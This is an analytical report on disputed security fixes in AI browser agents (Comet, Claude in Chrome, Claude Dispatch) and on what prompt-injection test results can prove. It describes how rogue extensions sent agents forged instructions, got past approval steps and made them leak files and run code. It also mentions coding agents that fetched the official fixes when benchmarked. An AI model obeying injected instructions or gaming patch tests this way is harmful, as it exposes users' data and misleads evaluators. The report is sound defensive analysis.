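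Michael Bargury, Zenity's co-founder, said of the August findings, "This is not a bug we can patch away" (CTech, *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers*). Zenity has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells a separate layer of protection. On December 4, the day Perplexity first contacted it to acknowledge the flaw, Zenity (2025) announced that its product would cover agentic browsers, and it announced $125 million in new funding in the week of the August presentation. But a University of Washington team with no product in the dispute also found a weakness in the design of these browsers. Four of the seven it studied, including Comet, gave attackers ways around the same-origin policy. The team carried out an attack only on OpenAI's Atlas; for Comet, it reported that the conditions for one were present.

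Zenity has not described these problems consistently. In March, Zenity (2026) announced "a family of critical vulnerabilities". Later that year, *PleaseFix* (Bargury, 2026), a summary of a conference talk, listed Comet's access to the user's files among several browsers' "design choices, not vulnerabilities". Some of the vendors that Zenity contacted about its August findings had made nearly the same argument, that the behavior was intended. A vendor that takes this view can leave the behavior unchanged without recording an unfixed flaw.

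### 1Password and someone else's agent

The calendar attack also put customers of 1Password, a password manager, at risk. In September 2025, Perplexity announced a partnership to integrate 1Password into Comet. In a companion post, Zenity Labs showed the agent opening a user's 1Password vault and sending a saved password to the attacker. In a second version, the agent changed the 1Password account's password and collected the other details needed to take over the account. A second login factor would have prevented the takeover, but not the theft of individual passwords.

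By default, 1Password's browser extension could stay unlocked for up to eight hours, and during that time it automatically signed the user in to the vault's website, so the agent did not have to break in. The extension could not detect that the agent was working for somebody else.

Zenity reported this attack to both companies on November 3. Three weeks later, 1Password concluded that the behavior was not a vulnerability in its product. That is defensible, but its customers' passwords were still exposed, and the company could not fix Comet. On January 30, 1Password published an advisory, marked the report as resolved, and added security settings that let users turn off automatic sign-in and make the extension ask before filling in a password.

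On February 13, Perplexity improved Comet's detection of the attack, required user confirmation more often, and let users block the agent from sites they choose. Zenity considered the last measure the strongest because it works regardless of what the model does.

But users had to find and change these settings themselves. Zenity wrote that turning on both of 1Password's new controls would have made the attack impossible, and that blocking the agent from 1Password's site would also have stopped it. Anyone who kept the default settings still depended on the model to spot the trick or ask first. Zenity's timeline lists no retest of the vault attack to show how well that worked. 1Password had already closed the report when Zenity published, but a user's safety still depended on settings in two companies' products. Zenity urged both companies to turn on their strongest protections by default.

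### Reports, retests and records

SquareX and Perplexity disagreed even about whether Perplexity had received a usable report. SquareX said it had submitted one through Perplexity's disclosure program and heard nothing back. Dwyer said SquareX had sent only a link to a Google document without context, and that Perplexity had asked for access and got no reply. The messages would probably settle this, but the press accounts quote none of them.

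Zenity reported its flaw through Bugcrowd, a bug bounty platform, so an outside company had a record of the report. Bugcrowd raised it to the top severity level on November 21. Even so, Zenity's timeline shows no direct contact from Perplexity until 43 days after the report. SquareX published after 15 days, when Perplexity's silence was still weak evidence that it was ignoring SquareX. Zenity planned to wait 90 days and extended that to 120 when it found the first bypass.

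The extra time let Zenity retest twice before publication. If it had accepted the January fix and published at once, it would have told Comet's users that their files were safe when a small change to the address still exposed them. SquareX had no repair to test before it published, and afterwards it could only rerun its demonstration, which no longer worked.

The public record of Perplexity's changes comes mostly from the people who found the flaws. Sharma said in November that Perplexity had not publicly documented the update that disabled the interface. Zenity published a dated history of both file patches, but it lists no Comet version numbers, so users cannot check whether their copy has either patch.

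## LayerX, Manifold and Anthropic: reports closed while the code stayed the same

Changes to Anthropic's browser agent are easier to trace than changes to Comet because the agent is a Google Chrome extension. Each release has a number, and anyone can download the code and read it. The extension, called both Claude for Chrome and Claude in Chrome, reads pages, clicks and types in the user's browser, using any accounts the user is logged in to. Between December 2025 and May 2026, three security companies told Anthropic that someone other than the user could give the extension instructions.

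### The right website, the wrong script

Anthropic's website, claude.ai, could send the extension the text of a task to run a tutorial for new users. The extension passed the text to Claude as if the user had typed it. *ShadowPrompt*, by the security company Koi, recounts how Koi found in December 2025 that the extension accepted such messages from any address ending in claude.ai. One of those addresses hosted another company's outdated CAPTCHA program, which tests whether a visitor is human, and a flaw in that program let any website send Claude instructions.

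On January 15, Anthropic restricted the messages to claude.ai itself. Koi retested three days later, and its attack failed. Anthropic closed the report, then reopened it because people with older copies of the extension would remain at risk until the CAPTCHA maker also repaired its program. Koi retested everything on February 24 and agreed that the flaw was fixed. Koi sells tools for monitoring extensions, so it was a rival finder, but it praised Anthropic's speed.

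The January fix reduced the number of websites that Claude's Chrome extension trusted, but a page on claude.ai can contain scripts that Anthropic didn't write, because other Chrome extensions can add scripts to pages the user opens. LayerX, a browser security company, found that Claude's extension could not tell those scripts from Anthropic's. It trusted messages based on the website they came from, without checking which script sent them. This was the root cause of the flaw known as ClaudeBleed.

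LayerX built an extension that sent Claude instructions in this way. Claude shared a private Google Drive file with an outsider, took source code from a private GitHub repository, and emailed a summary of the user's last five messages to a stranger, then deleted the sent copy. The user still had to install an extension that ran scripts on claude.ai, so the attack was a little harder than LayerX's emphasis on the lack of declared permissions suggests.

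### An approval step instead of the promised fix

LayerX reported the flaw on April 27, when the current version was 1.0.69. Anthropic replied the next day that the report was a duplicate and that "a fix that removes the affected message handler has been merged". A message handler is the code that receives a message and acts on it. Merging a fix means adding it to the product's main code for a later release.

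Version 1.0.70 came out on May 6 with the handler still in it. Anthropic had added an approval step, so that Claude asked the user before opening, interacting with or summarizing a page. The request appeared in Claude's side panel, where another extension cannot click.

LayerX got around this in two ways. Some users had chosen the "Act without asking" mode, in which no request appeared, and LayerX could detect when it was on. For everyone else, LayerX could open a second side panel that behaved as if that mode were on. Its video shows version 1.0.70 sharing a Drive file named "Top Secret" with an outsider.

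The approval step leaves the underlying flaw in place, because the extension still doesn't check who sent a request. The step protects users only if they notice that the task isn't theirs, and it doesn't protect those who have turned it off. LayerX had already shown that an attacker who controls the page can undermine approvals. It satisfied Claude's earlier requests for confirmation by repeatedly sending "Yes, proceed", and it relabeled a "Share" button so that Claude took it for something harmless. If the extension checked the sender, forged requests would fail in every mode without anyone having to judge them.

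LayerX was a little unfair about the promise, though. It wrote that Anthropic had promised a fix in the next version, but in the reply it quotes, Anthropic promised one in "an upcoming extension release". Anthropic made a second change that month. According to The Hacker News, a security news site, it stopped accepting any text the page supplied and limited outside requests to nine fixed tasks written into the extension. LayerX could still send its own instructions to version 1.0.70, and the task list was in place by 1.0.72, so it probably arrived in one of the two releases after LayerX's test. It is unclear whether Anthropic ever removed the handler. CyberScoop's *Flaw in Claude's Chrome extension* reports that the company did not respond to a request for comment.

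### Manifold's two reports

The same CyberScoop article quotes Ax Sharma, head of research at the security company Manifold, on what ClaudeBleed meant for the industry. On May 21, Manifold reported two flaws it had found in version 1.0.72.

The first concerned the nine tasks. Three were practice exercises, three worked with DoorDash, Salesforce and Zillow, and three read the user's Gmail, latest Google document and calendar. The extension started a task when a particular button on claude.ai was clicked. Browsers record whether a click came from a person or a script, but the extension didn't check, so another extension could create the button and click it with a script. Manifold demonstrated this by running a short script in the browser's developer console on claude.ai. This was a shortcut, like SquareX's use of developer mode in Comet. It was a fairer one, though, because LayerX had already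 shown that another extension could run scripts on that page.

The second flaw was in how the side panel started. If the panel's address contained a certain setting, Claude started working without asking permission for anything. A red warning appeared only once the session was running. Manifold knew of no way for an outsider to add the setting, since only the extension could build the address.

Anthropic acknowledged both reports the next day and later closed them. It closed the first because the earlier ClaudeBleed ticket already covered the underlying problem, and said that ticket "remains open pending a complete fix". It closed the second as informative, the label for a report that requires no action. Anthropic then marked the ClaudeBleed ticket resolved some time before June 9.

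Press accounts disagree on how Anthropic labeled Manifold's two reports when it closed them. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) says that Anthropic closed both "as resolved". The Hacker News gives more detail, and TechRadar's *The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript* agrees with it on the reason for closing each report, so Malwarebytes has probably confused the reports with the ticket that covered one of them.

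Anthropic's first reply, in late May, amounted to the vendor's own statement that ClaudeBleed was not completely fixed. Version 1.0.75 followed before June 9; a Chrome Web Store listing dates it to June 3. According to TechRadar, Manifold compared every release from 1.0.73 to 1.0.80 and found the code behind both flaws byte-for-byte identical to the code it had first reported. So if the ticket was marked resolved because of one of those releases, the fix was not in the code that accepted forged clicks. On July 7, Manifold tried both flaws on version 1.0.80, released that day, and both still worked.

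### The Hacker News reads the code

Readers had only Manifold's account until The Hacker News checked the code itself. It downloaded version 1.0.80 from the Chrome Web Store, unpacked it and went through all 90 of its JavaScript bundles, the files that contain the extension's code. It found that the button still responded to any click without checking whether the click was real, and that the side panel still took its permission setting from its own address. It published these findings on July 14.

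This is the strongest evidence in any of the browser disputes so far. The Hacker News was not selling protection against the flaw, and it named the version it examined, so anyone can check the same package. It also read every bundle, so it would have found a repair in another file, the possibility that left Garware's LlamaIndex case unresolved. The Hacker News does not say it ran the attack, but Manifold had done so on the same version.

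The inspection was possible because Chrome runs extensions on the user's computer, so Anthropic has to deliver the code to everyone who installs its extension. If the same flaw had been on Anthropic's servers, The Hacker News could only have repeated the attack from outside, and nobody but Anthropic could have compared July's code with May's.

The Hacker News could not find out what "resolved" meant, even with the code. Anthropic might have been planning a further fix or might have decided that the remaining risk did not justify one. The site found no CVE record for either flaw and no advisory from Anthropic.

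### The case for Anthropic's decisions

The case for Anthropic's decisions is better than a reader of the headlines would expect. Anthropic had published no response to Manifold by July 14, so that case has to rest on the replies Manifold received and on the product itself.

The task list removed most of what made ClaudeBleed alarming. LayerX's demonstrations depended on telling Claude which file to share and whom to email, which an attacker limited to nine fixed tasks can't do. The Hacker News calls the list "a real improvement". The attacker may not see the results either, because they appear in the side panel, which LayerX couldn't read from the page. Neither The Hacker News nor TechRadar reports that Manifold extracted anyone's email this way. A forged task could still do some damage, since one task clicks the unsubscribe links in promotional messages in the user's inbox and another modifies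 sales leads in Salesforce.

In the default mode, the user also had to approve the task before Claude read anything. Manifold accordingly rated the forged click 7.7 on the standard ten-point severity scale in the default mode, and 9.6 when the user had chosen "Act without asking". An approval box may be a poor fix for the root cause, but it protects a user who reads it and clicks "no".

On the second flaw, Anthropic replied that the extension uses the setting only for tasks the user has already told it to run unattended. Manifold agreed that there was no direct way to exploit it remotely. Bounty programs receive many reports of things that would be dangerous if some other flaw existed, and it's reasonable not to treat them all as vulnerabilities. But LayerX's finding two weeks earlier weakens this argument. It found that an attacker could open a side panel in version 1.0.70 that skipped the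 approval step. LayerX doesn't say exactly how it did this, so it may have used a different mechanism. Still, another mistake that let an attacker open such a panel would make Manifold's second flaw serious.

Closing the forged-click report under the ClaudeBleed ticket was also defensible. Both flaws come from a failure to establish who is making a request, and a vendor that fixes the root cause should not need a separate ticket for every way of exploiting it. Manifold's suggested repair, a single line that rejects clicks made by scripts, would have left the root cause in place, since a script that controls the page might still trick the user into making a real click.

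Anthropic told Manifold that the ClaudeBleed ticket would stay open until there was a complete fix, then marked it resolved while another extension could still start Claude's tasks. If Anthropic had decided that the task list and the approval box were enough, it could honestly have said that it accepted the remaining risk, and many users might have agreed. The missing check was only one line, so it's hard to see why eight releases went out without it, even if a better repair was on the way.

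### What changed after July

On August 26, Anthropic moved the extension from beta to general release on all its paid plans. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* deals mainly with prompt injection and reports attack success rates at or near zero with the company's newest models and safeguards. It does not mention ClaudeBleed or Manifold's reports.

The release did weaken one of the arguments above. Claude now approves its own actions if a classifier, a program trained to sort safe actions from unsafe ones, labels them safe and consistent with the user's request. Users can turn this off. By late November, the side panel started in this automatic mode, according to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome*. The old default, "Ask before acting", had become an option called "Manually approve", according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*. As a result, a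 forged task that would have brought up an approval box by default in July would usually have gone to a classifier instead in November.

The classifier is a safeguard that "Act without asking" lacked in July, as far as the published accounts show. But it may be the wrong safeguard for this flaw, because it compares each action with the user's request. If a forged click can still start the Gmail task, the request on record is to read the user's Gmail, so reading it would match the request. Anthropic doesn't explain how the classifier treats a request the user never made, so someone would have to test this.

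Anthropic may also have removed the old code. On most plans the side panel now runs as a session of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, and Anthropic could easily have replaced the tutorial button when it made that change. Users can still switch back to the classic panel, so a tester would need to check both.

Extension Auditor's *Claude Chrome extension security report* shows how easy it would be to check whether an extension's code has changed. The site archives released versions of browser extensions and offers a tool for comparing the code of any two. It listed Claude's extension as having reached version 1.0.105 on November 4, with 21 million users, up from the roughly 3 million Koi counted earlier in the year. The site had not reviewed any release after 1.0.93, which it rated "caution" because the permissions in the package didn't match those in the store listing. That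 mismatch is unrelated to ClaudeBleed, but it is a good reason to check that the package under inspection is the one users receive.

The classifier would be harder to examine. Anthropic says the automatic check has access to the latest screenshot and the company can keep a copy, which suggests that at least part of the check runs on its servers. A reader with the package could see whether the extension now rejects scripted clicks, but probably not how the classifier decides.

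### Is ClaudeBleed closed?

On September 4, Borah (2026) wrote of Koi's flaw and ClaudeBleed in *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model* that "Both bugs are closed." Borah works for Akto, which sells security for AI agents, and so had little reason to flatter Anthropic. Borah says version 1.0.41 fixed Koi's flaw, and Koi's retest supports this. The only version Borah names for ClaudeBleed is 1.0.70, which the same article describes as a partial fix that researchers bypassed within a day.

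It helps to separate what an attacker's extension could make Claude do in each version:

| Version | Follow the attacker's own instructions | Start one of the nine fixed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0.69 (April 22) | Yes | No separate test |
| 1.0.70 (May 6) | Yes, by avoiding the approval step | No separate test |
| 1.0.72 (by May 21) | Apparently not | Yes |
| 1.0.80 (July 7) | Apparently not | Yes |
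| 1.0.105 (November 4) | No published test | No published test |

On this evidence, ClaudeBleed was partly fixed on July 14. Anthropic had apparently stopped the attack LayerX demonstrated, but the root cause remained, and Manifold could still exploit it in a more limited way. Borah may have meant only that Anthropic had closed its tickets, which was true. If Anthropic had since repaired the code, Borah's sentence would also be true of the product, but no public statement or test identifies a version with that repair. Anthropic's *Release notes*, which run to November 12, don't list one, though they mostly announce features and might well omit it.

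### Claude Dispatch: removing the feature

A week before Manifold's reports, Forever Security, which sells protection for company computers, told Anthropic about a related flaw in a different product, Claude Dispatch. Introduced in March 2026, Dispatch lets people send tasks from their phone to Claude Desktop, an agent that can run commands on their computer. Forever Security found that Dispatch also accepted instructions from an ordinary logged-in session on claude.ai, even though the website showed no link to it. Weizman's *ThisBash Escape*, published on November 4, describes how a browser extension could use this to run programs on the user's computer.

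In Weizman's test, a script on the claude.ai page sent Claude four messages asking it to install a software package. When Claude hesitated, a message in the user's voice reassured it. Claude also asked for approval, but this time the "Allow" buttons were on the web page, which the script controlled, so the script clicked them. The package then opened the Calculator app, a standard harmless way to prove that an attacker could have run anything. Weizman adds that the extension could be on one computer and Claude Desktop on another. The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026) notes that the test used a single computer and that the researchers described the two-computer attack without showing it.

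Anthropic accepted the report as valid on May 19 but closed it as a duplicate of an issue it had found internally. The researchers say Anthropic told them on October 13 that it would retire Dispatch, aiming for the end of October.

Retiring a feature can be an excellent repair. It removes the root cause, and an outsider can confirm it by checking that the feature no longer accepts commands, without testing many rewordings of an attack. But users lose something they may rely on. Anthropic could perhaps have avoided that by refusing commands from the website while keeping the phone app working, though outsiders can't tell how hard that would have been.

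But retiring Dispatch protects users only once it happens. Weizman published 174 days after reporting the flaw, and the researchers said then that it still worked. Two days later, The Hacker News checked Anthropic's help page and found no mention of a retirement. Dispatch was closed to new users, but people on some plans who already had it could "keep using it for now". These users were therefore still at risk, and the help page gave them no reason to stop. The flaw should be listed as unfixed until Anthropic switches Dispatch off for them too.

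More broadly, Weizman objects that Anthropic is removing one feature but keeping the design, which lets a web page direct an agent on the user's computer. Claude Code Remote Control and Claude Cowork sessions also work this way, and Weizman writes that extensions can carry out "the very same attack" through them. That is plausible, but Weizman has not published a test of either and promises a follow-up. Web access is part of the purpose of both features, so Anthropic can't just block it as it might have done with Dispatch.

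Since June 25, according to its release notes, Anthropic has let administrators of Team and Enterprise accounts require members to verify a device before using it to control Claude Code sessions remotely. That might stop an extension on an unverified home computer from reaching a work laptop. It would do less against an extension in the browser of a verified device, and individual accounts don't have the setting.

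## Claude in Chrome's zero attack rate: what tests can show

Claude in Chrome began in August 2025 as a pilot for 1,000 subscribers. Anthropic said it still had to fix vulnerabilities before a general release. In its tests, prompt injections succeeded 23.6 percent of the time without new safeguards and 11.2 percent of the time with them. Willison (2025) called the lower number "a catastrophic failure rate". At the general release a year later, Anthropic reported that no attack had succeeded against Sonnet 5 or Opus 5, two of its newest models, with all its safeguards on.

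This result concerns attacks that fool the model, like the one Brave used on Comet. It doesn't apply to the forged clicks that Manifold reported, which start a task without having to fool the model. A repair for the first kind of attack may only change how often the model follows an attacker's instructions. Nobody can confirm such a repair by inspecting the code, so judging it depends heavily on how the vendor tested it.

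### How Anthropic tested it

Anthropic's announcement contains two results of zero. The first comes from an old test that the company designed for the pilot. Anthropic retired it because its attacks no longer worked on Sonnet 5, Opus 5 or Fable 5, even with the extra safeguards off. The second comes from a newer test with stronger attacks from professional red-teamers, who attack systems to test them. Those attacks succeeded 3.8 percent of the time against Opus 5 without the safeguards. None succeeded once Anthropic turned on both the probes, which scan what the agent reads for hidden instructions, and the classifier, which checks each action against the user's request. Against Fable 5, 0.3 percent of attacks succeeded despite both safeguards, all in scenarios that Anthropic considered low-severity.

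The announcement doesn't give the number of attacks. Anthropic had published more detail in July in the system card for Opus 5, the report it releases with a new model. That test had 129 scenarios, each with an attack that the agent was sure to see on a page or in a screenshot. The attacker got ten attempts at each scenario, or 1,290 in all, and a program checked whether each attempt had worked. Against Opus 5 alone, 3.7 percent of attempts succeeded, and with both safeguards on, none did. The figures are close enough to August's that the two tests were probably the same or nearly the same.

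It is less clear whether the attackers could adapt to the system they were attacking. In July Anthropic called the test "adaptive". In September its system card for Fable 5.1 described a 110-scenario version, dropped that word, and explained that the attacks had been developed against an older model, Opus 4.7, and then reused on newer ones. If the July attacks had the same origin, the zero attack rate means that attacks built to beat Opus 4.7 did not beat Opus 5 and its safeguards. That is good news, but an attacker who could practice on the current product might do better.

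In June, Anthropic reported that 6.5 percent of attack attempts on Mythos 5 had succeeded with the safeguards then in use, with successes in 25 of the 129 scenarios. It revised the safeguards in response and ran the test again, and no attacks succeeded. The July test of Opus 5 apparently used the same scenarios and the revised safeguards. Anthropic says it keeps the scenarios out of training, and nothing suggests that it wrote the new safeguards to recognize these particular attacks. But it had seen which attacks succeeded before it made the changes, so the second run was closer to a retest of known attacks than to a new test.

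### What 1,290 failures prove

Suppose every attempt has the same chance of success, p, and no attempt affects another. The chance of n failures in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A long run of failures would be very unlikely if p were large, so the run sets an upper limit on p. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would produce such a run less than 5 percent of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives an upper limit of roughly 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

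A vendor that sees no successful attacks in 100 attempts can say with 95 percent confidence that the true success rate is below about 3 percent. The upper bound falls to about 0.3 percent after 1,000 attempts and is 0.23 percent after Anthropic's 1,290. A tester needs 299 consecutive failed attacks to rule out a rate of 1 percent. Someone who reruns a finder's demonstration ten times and sees it fail each time has ruled out only rates above about 26 percent.

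An attacker with 100 tries at a 1 percent success rate has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. At Anthropic's ceiling of 0.23 percent, the chance is still about 21 percent. The attacker can also spread the tries across many people. If the true rate were 0.23 percent, an email sent to 10,000 people whose agents read it would take over about 23 of those agents. The true rate could also be far lower, or zero, and the test can't distinguish between these possibilities.

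All of this assumes that the attempts are independent, and Anthropic's own figures show that they aren't. With the safeguards off, about 48 of the 1,290 attempts on Opus 5 succeeded, all in 11 scenarios. If those successes had been scattered at random, they would have occurred in about 40 scenarios. Some scenarios are evidently much easier to attack than others, so a tester learns less from ten attempts at one scenario than from single attempts at ten different ones. It is therefore safer to count scenarios. No successes in 129 scenarios means that an attacker with ten tries would succeed in fewer than about 2.3 percent of scenarios like these, which is a much weaker claim than that fewer than 0.23 percent of attempts would succeed.

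Repeated attacks can be less dangerous than the success rate of a single attempt implies, because successes may cluster in certain scenarios. VentureBeat reported in 2026 on tests of an earlier model, Opus 4.6, operating a computer through its screen. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. If the attempts had been independent, at least one of 200 would almost certainly have succeeded, but the actual figure was 78.6 percent, and in some scenarios the model resisted all 200.

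The ceiling also applies only to the product that was tested. Anthropic ran its browser test in Claude Cowork with automatic approval on, so the result doesn't directly cover people who approve actions themselves or have switched back to the classic side panel. The named model may not even be the one that answers, because an older model may answer instead when a request triggers one of Anthropic's filters for dangerous biology or hacking. In the September test of Fable 5.1 without safeguards, older models answered in 16 percent of attempts but accounted for 21 of the 29 successful attacks. Models can be replaced quickly, too. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced replacements on November 9, less than eleven weeks after the general release.

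The most important assumption is that future attacks will resemble the ones tested. The 95 percent figure refers to attacks drawn at random from the same pool, but real attackers discard what fails and build on what works. Running the same 129 scenarios a million times would give a very precise estimate of how often those attacks succeed, but it would not set an upper limit on the success rate of an attack that nobody has written yet.

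### What happens when the attacks improve

Researchers had good evidence of this problem well before Anthropic's release. In January 2025, the US government's AI Safety Institute reported tests of an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest attack in an existing public test set succeeded 11 percent of the time, while the strongest new attack red-teamers developed for that model succeeded 81 percent of the time. Repeating attacks also raised the average success rate over a set of harmful tasks, from 57 percent after one attempt to 80 percent after 25.

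That October, in *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defenses against prompt injection and related tricks. The inventors of most of these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defense, they succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them. Those models and defenses are old now, but the general finding has held up better than the exact numbers. Anthropic itself cites the paper when it warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give "a false sense of security".

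Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.5 are a more recent example. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that 1.4 percent of attacks succeeded against the model with improved safeguards. An automated attacker combined techniques known to work and made 100 attempts per environment, for a total of between 2,200 and 3,200. In August 2026, Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 again, with the strongest safeguards from that November, against a newer set of attacks, and 16.7 percent succeeded, twelve times the earlier rate. The comparison isn't exact, because Anthropic had also changed how the model reasoned during the test and how it graded the results. But better attacks are the most likely reason for most of the difference, and it would have been a serious mistake to treat 1.4 percent as a lasting property of the product.

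The jump was even larger in coding tasks. The security company Gray Swan makes an automated attacker called Shade, which learns from its failures. In its September card, Anthropic reported results for two versions of Shade, each with 200 attempts at the same 40 scenarios. Against Opus 5 with probes on, the older version succeeded in 0.39 percent of attempts. The newer one, which had trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded in 18.21 percent. The number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 11 to all 40.

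The 18 percent doesn't carry over to Claude in Chrome, because the tests used coding tasks, the results cover the probes but not the action classifier, and Shade had practiced on the same scenarios used in the test. Anthropic calls this a "highly permissive threat model", and it's right that real attackers rarely get so much practice and that they risk being detected when they try. Still, the low figure depended on the attacker's skill, and in a retest it would have looked like strong evidence of a repair.

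Human attackers are useful because they can respond to what the model does. In June 2026, Anthropic described a week-long contest in which Gray Swan paid expert red-teamers for successful attacks on several companies' models, without telling them which model was which. The contest covered 11 scenarios in coding, computer use and other tool use. Only 0.19 percent of attacks worked on Sonnet 5, against 14.29 percent on the weakest model. Anthropic's models competed without the extra protections in its products, which makes the result more impressive. The rules credited each person with at most one success per scenario and model, so the rate describes how hard it was to find an attack that worked. An attacker who already has one may succeed much more often. When Anthropic published a zero attack rate for Opus 5 in July, the equivalent contest for that model was still being set up.

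### When a patch stops the crash

Tests of ordinary code can mislead in a similar way. Whoever finds a flaw usually supplies a proof of concept, an input that triggers it. A patch can pass a test with that input even if the fix is incomplete. Researchers who grade AI-written patches have measured how often patches that pass this test fail a stricter one.

Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, collected 112 old bugs from 84 open-source projects. They gave AI agents the faulty code and a description of the bug, then tested each patch. The program had to build, the proof of concept had to run ten times without a crash (in case the bug appeared only sometimes), and the project's existing tests had to pass. Finally, Le and colleagues ran tests that the agents hadn't seen, which the project's developers had written when they originally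 fixed the bug.

With Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the three models compared, 90.2 percent of patches stopped the crash, but only 60.7 percent passed the developers' stricter tests. Of the 101 patches that stopped the crash, 33 failed those tests. For Sonnet 4.0, an older model, 44 percent of the patches that stopped the crash failed them. The projects' existing tests were little help in catching the bad patches, since about 95 percent of Opus 4.7's patches passed them.

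A bug in the programming language PHP shows how this happens. A function that produces a range of values between two endpoints crashed on an unusual combination of inputs because it treated one type of data as another. The developers corrected the faulty comparison. Another plausible patch adds a check where the crash occurred and refuses any input that isn't text. Both patches stop the crash and pass the old tests. But the second also rejects a number combined with text, which PHP is supposed to accept, and only the developers' new test catches that.

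In this example, the patch stops the crash but breaks a feature. The figure of a third therefore includes both patches that only hid a symptom and patches that fixed the flaw but damaged something nearby, so it doesn't mean that a third of the patches left the bug in place. *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026) mostly describes the first kind, which block the path to the crash but leave the flaw in place. The difference matters a great deal to users, but someone who checks only the proof of concept will miss both problems.

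Newer agents score even higher on that check. *PatchBench* (2026) reports that OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 97.3 percent of the 300 tasks in an older benchmark. Each task came with a single proof of concept, and the bugs were public, so the agent may have remembered the developers' patches. Le and colleagues caught agents finding answers more directly. One searched the web and fetched the official fix within its first four steps. Such a patch may be good, but it is weak evidence that the agent could repair a flaw nobody has fixed before.

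### Three standards of proof

Replaying the original attack is the weakest way to support a claim that a flaw is fixed, but it is worth doing first because the claim is wrong if the attack still works. If the attack fails, either the vendor has changed something or the tester was unlucky. One careful replay is enough to show that the original attack no longer works when the flaw is in code that behaves the same way every time. Showing the same for a model's behavior can take hundreds of replays, and the tester should publish the number.

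A higher standard is to test new variants of an attack, written by someone who has seen the fix and is trying to get around it, as Zenity did with Comet's block on local files. When a variant gets past a fix in code, it usually points to a specific mistake that the developers can correct. For a model, these tests are the best evidence available, but their results apply only to attackers about as skilled as those who took part, and they go out of date. A useful report would state the version and date, the number of scenarios and attempts, and whether the attackers could practice against the same safeguards that users have.

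The highest standard is to inspect the root cause. A reader of the code checks whether every route to the dangerous action now has the check that was missing, as The Hacker News did with Claude's extension. This is the right standard for code flaws because the reader can find a route that no tester thought to try. The fix should also be tested, since a check can be present and still be wrong. Inspection doesn't work for the model itself. Training the model to resist more attacks makes it less likely to obey strangers, but only further attacks can measure by how much.

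### Can anyone fix prompt injection?

Like OpenAI, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre doubts that anyone can fully solve prompt injection. In December 2025, it compared the problem with SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a website ends up as a command to its database. Programmers learned to prevent that by sending commands and data to the database separately. A language model has no such separation, so the agency doubted that prompt injection would ever be prevented as completely and advised designers to limit the harm a successful attack can do.

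The Decoder's headline when Opus 5 came out, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, suggests that this pessimism may be out of date. The fall from 23.6 percent to zero in under a year is an achievement, even though the tests changed, and an attack that works once in a thousand tries is far less useful to a criminal than one that works once in four. But the zero doesn't contradict OpenAI or the British agency, because neither denied that vendors could make attacks rare. Anthropic called prompt injection "a moving target" in its August announcement and doesn't claim to have solved it.

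The more hopeful reply is that a vendor can leave the model imperfect and restrict what the agent can do. WorkOS, a company that sells login and access-control software, argues that a coding environment where attacks had failed was safe because even a fully persuaded model could do little damage there. The principle is sound, but this example is doubtful support for it. Attack success rates count how often the model obeys the attacker, so narrow permissions wouldn't by themselves reduce the rate to zero. The stronger version of Shade also later succeeded in every coding scenario.

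A tester can verify a limit on an agent's permissions by assuming that an attacker fully controls the model and trying the forbidden action directly, without having to deceive the model. Suppose an email agent's software is meant to block forwarding while the agent reads mail from strangers. If the tester, acting as the user, orders the agent to forward an invoice then and the software blocks it, a stranger's cleverly worded message shouldn't succeed either. The tester still has to look for other ways to get the email forwarded, ideally by reading the code, but no longer has to guess what future attackers might write.

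Such limits can contain mistakes, as Zenity showed when it got past Comet's file block twice. They also make the agent less useful. An agent that can't forward mail can't forward it for its user, and an agent whose job is to answer strangers' email needs the same permission that an attacker wants. For tasks like that, the vendor has to rely partly on the model's judgment, and the claim that the agent is safe has to rest on attack success rates.

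Anthropic's action classifier blocks actions before they happen, but unlike a limit on permissions, it judges each action separately and can be wrong. Testers have to attack it to measure how often it is wrong, and a result of zero successful attacks is informative only if they were skilled and made enough attempts.

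## The CVE Program: how its disputes are decided

The CVE Program has a written procedure for disagreements, with appeals and a final ruling, which the browser disputes lacked. A finder can request a CVE record for a flaw that a vendor denies, and a vendor can contest a record it considers wrong. The program decides whether a flaw exists and whether its record is accurate, and it addresses whether a repair works only indirectly.

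### The vendor decides first

CNAs do the program's daily work, assigning identifiers and publishing records. The CVE Program's May newsletter, *CVE Announce* (2026), reports 517 of them. Each CNA answers either to a Root, which supervises CNAs and hears appeals from their decisions, or directly to one of the two Top-Level Roots, CISA and MITRE. MITRE is a nonprofit that also runs the program's infrastructure. The Council of Roots can make the final decision in a dispute. The CVE Board approves the rules and can revoke a CNA's status.

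The CNA whose scope fits a flaw most closely, often the vendor, has what the CVE Program calls the right of first refusal. The vendor usually understands the product best, and if finders could choose any CNA, the same flaw might get several identifiers. Vendors also like the control. The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, have decided for themselves which curl flaws get a record since they became a CNA, which they say in daniel.haxx.se's *a CVE dispute* means "No more bogus CVEs."

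The arrangement now covers some of the companies in the agent disputes. *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026) reports that Anthropic became a CNA on July 28, 2026, for the software and services it develops. Two weeks earlier, The Hacker News had reported finding no CVE record for the two flaws Manifold found. In May, Manifold could have asked MITRE for an identifier if Anthropic wouldn't request one, but a finder with a similar flaw today has to ask Anthropic first.

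An appeal can go back to the organization that made the decision. Google is a CNA and also the Root for companies owned by its parent, Alphabet, so someone who objects to Google's decision about a Google product would normally have to appeal to Google before they could go to MITRE.

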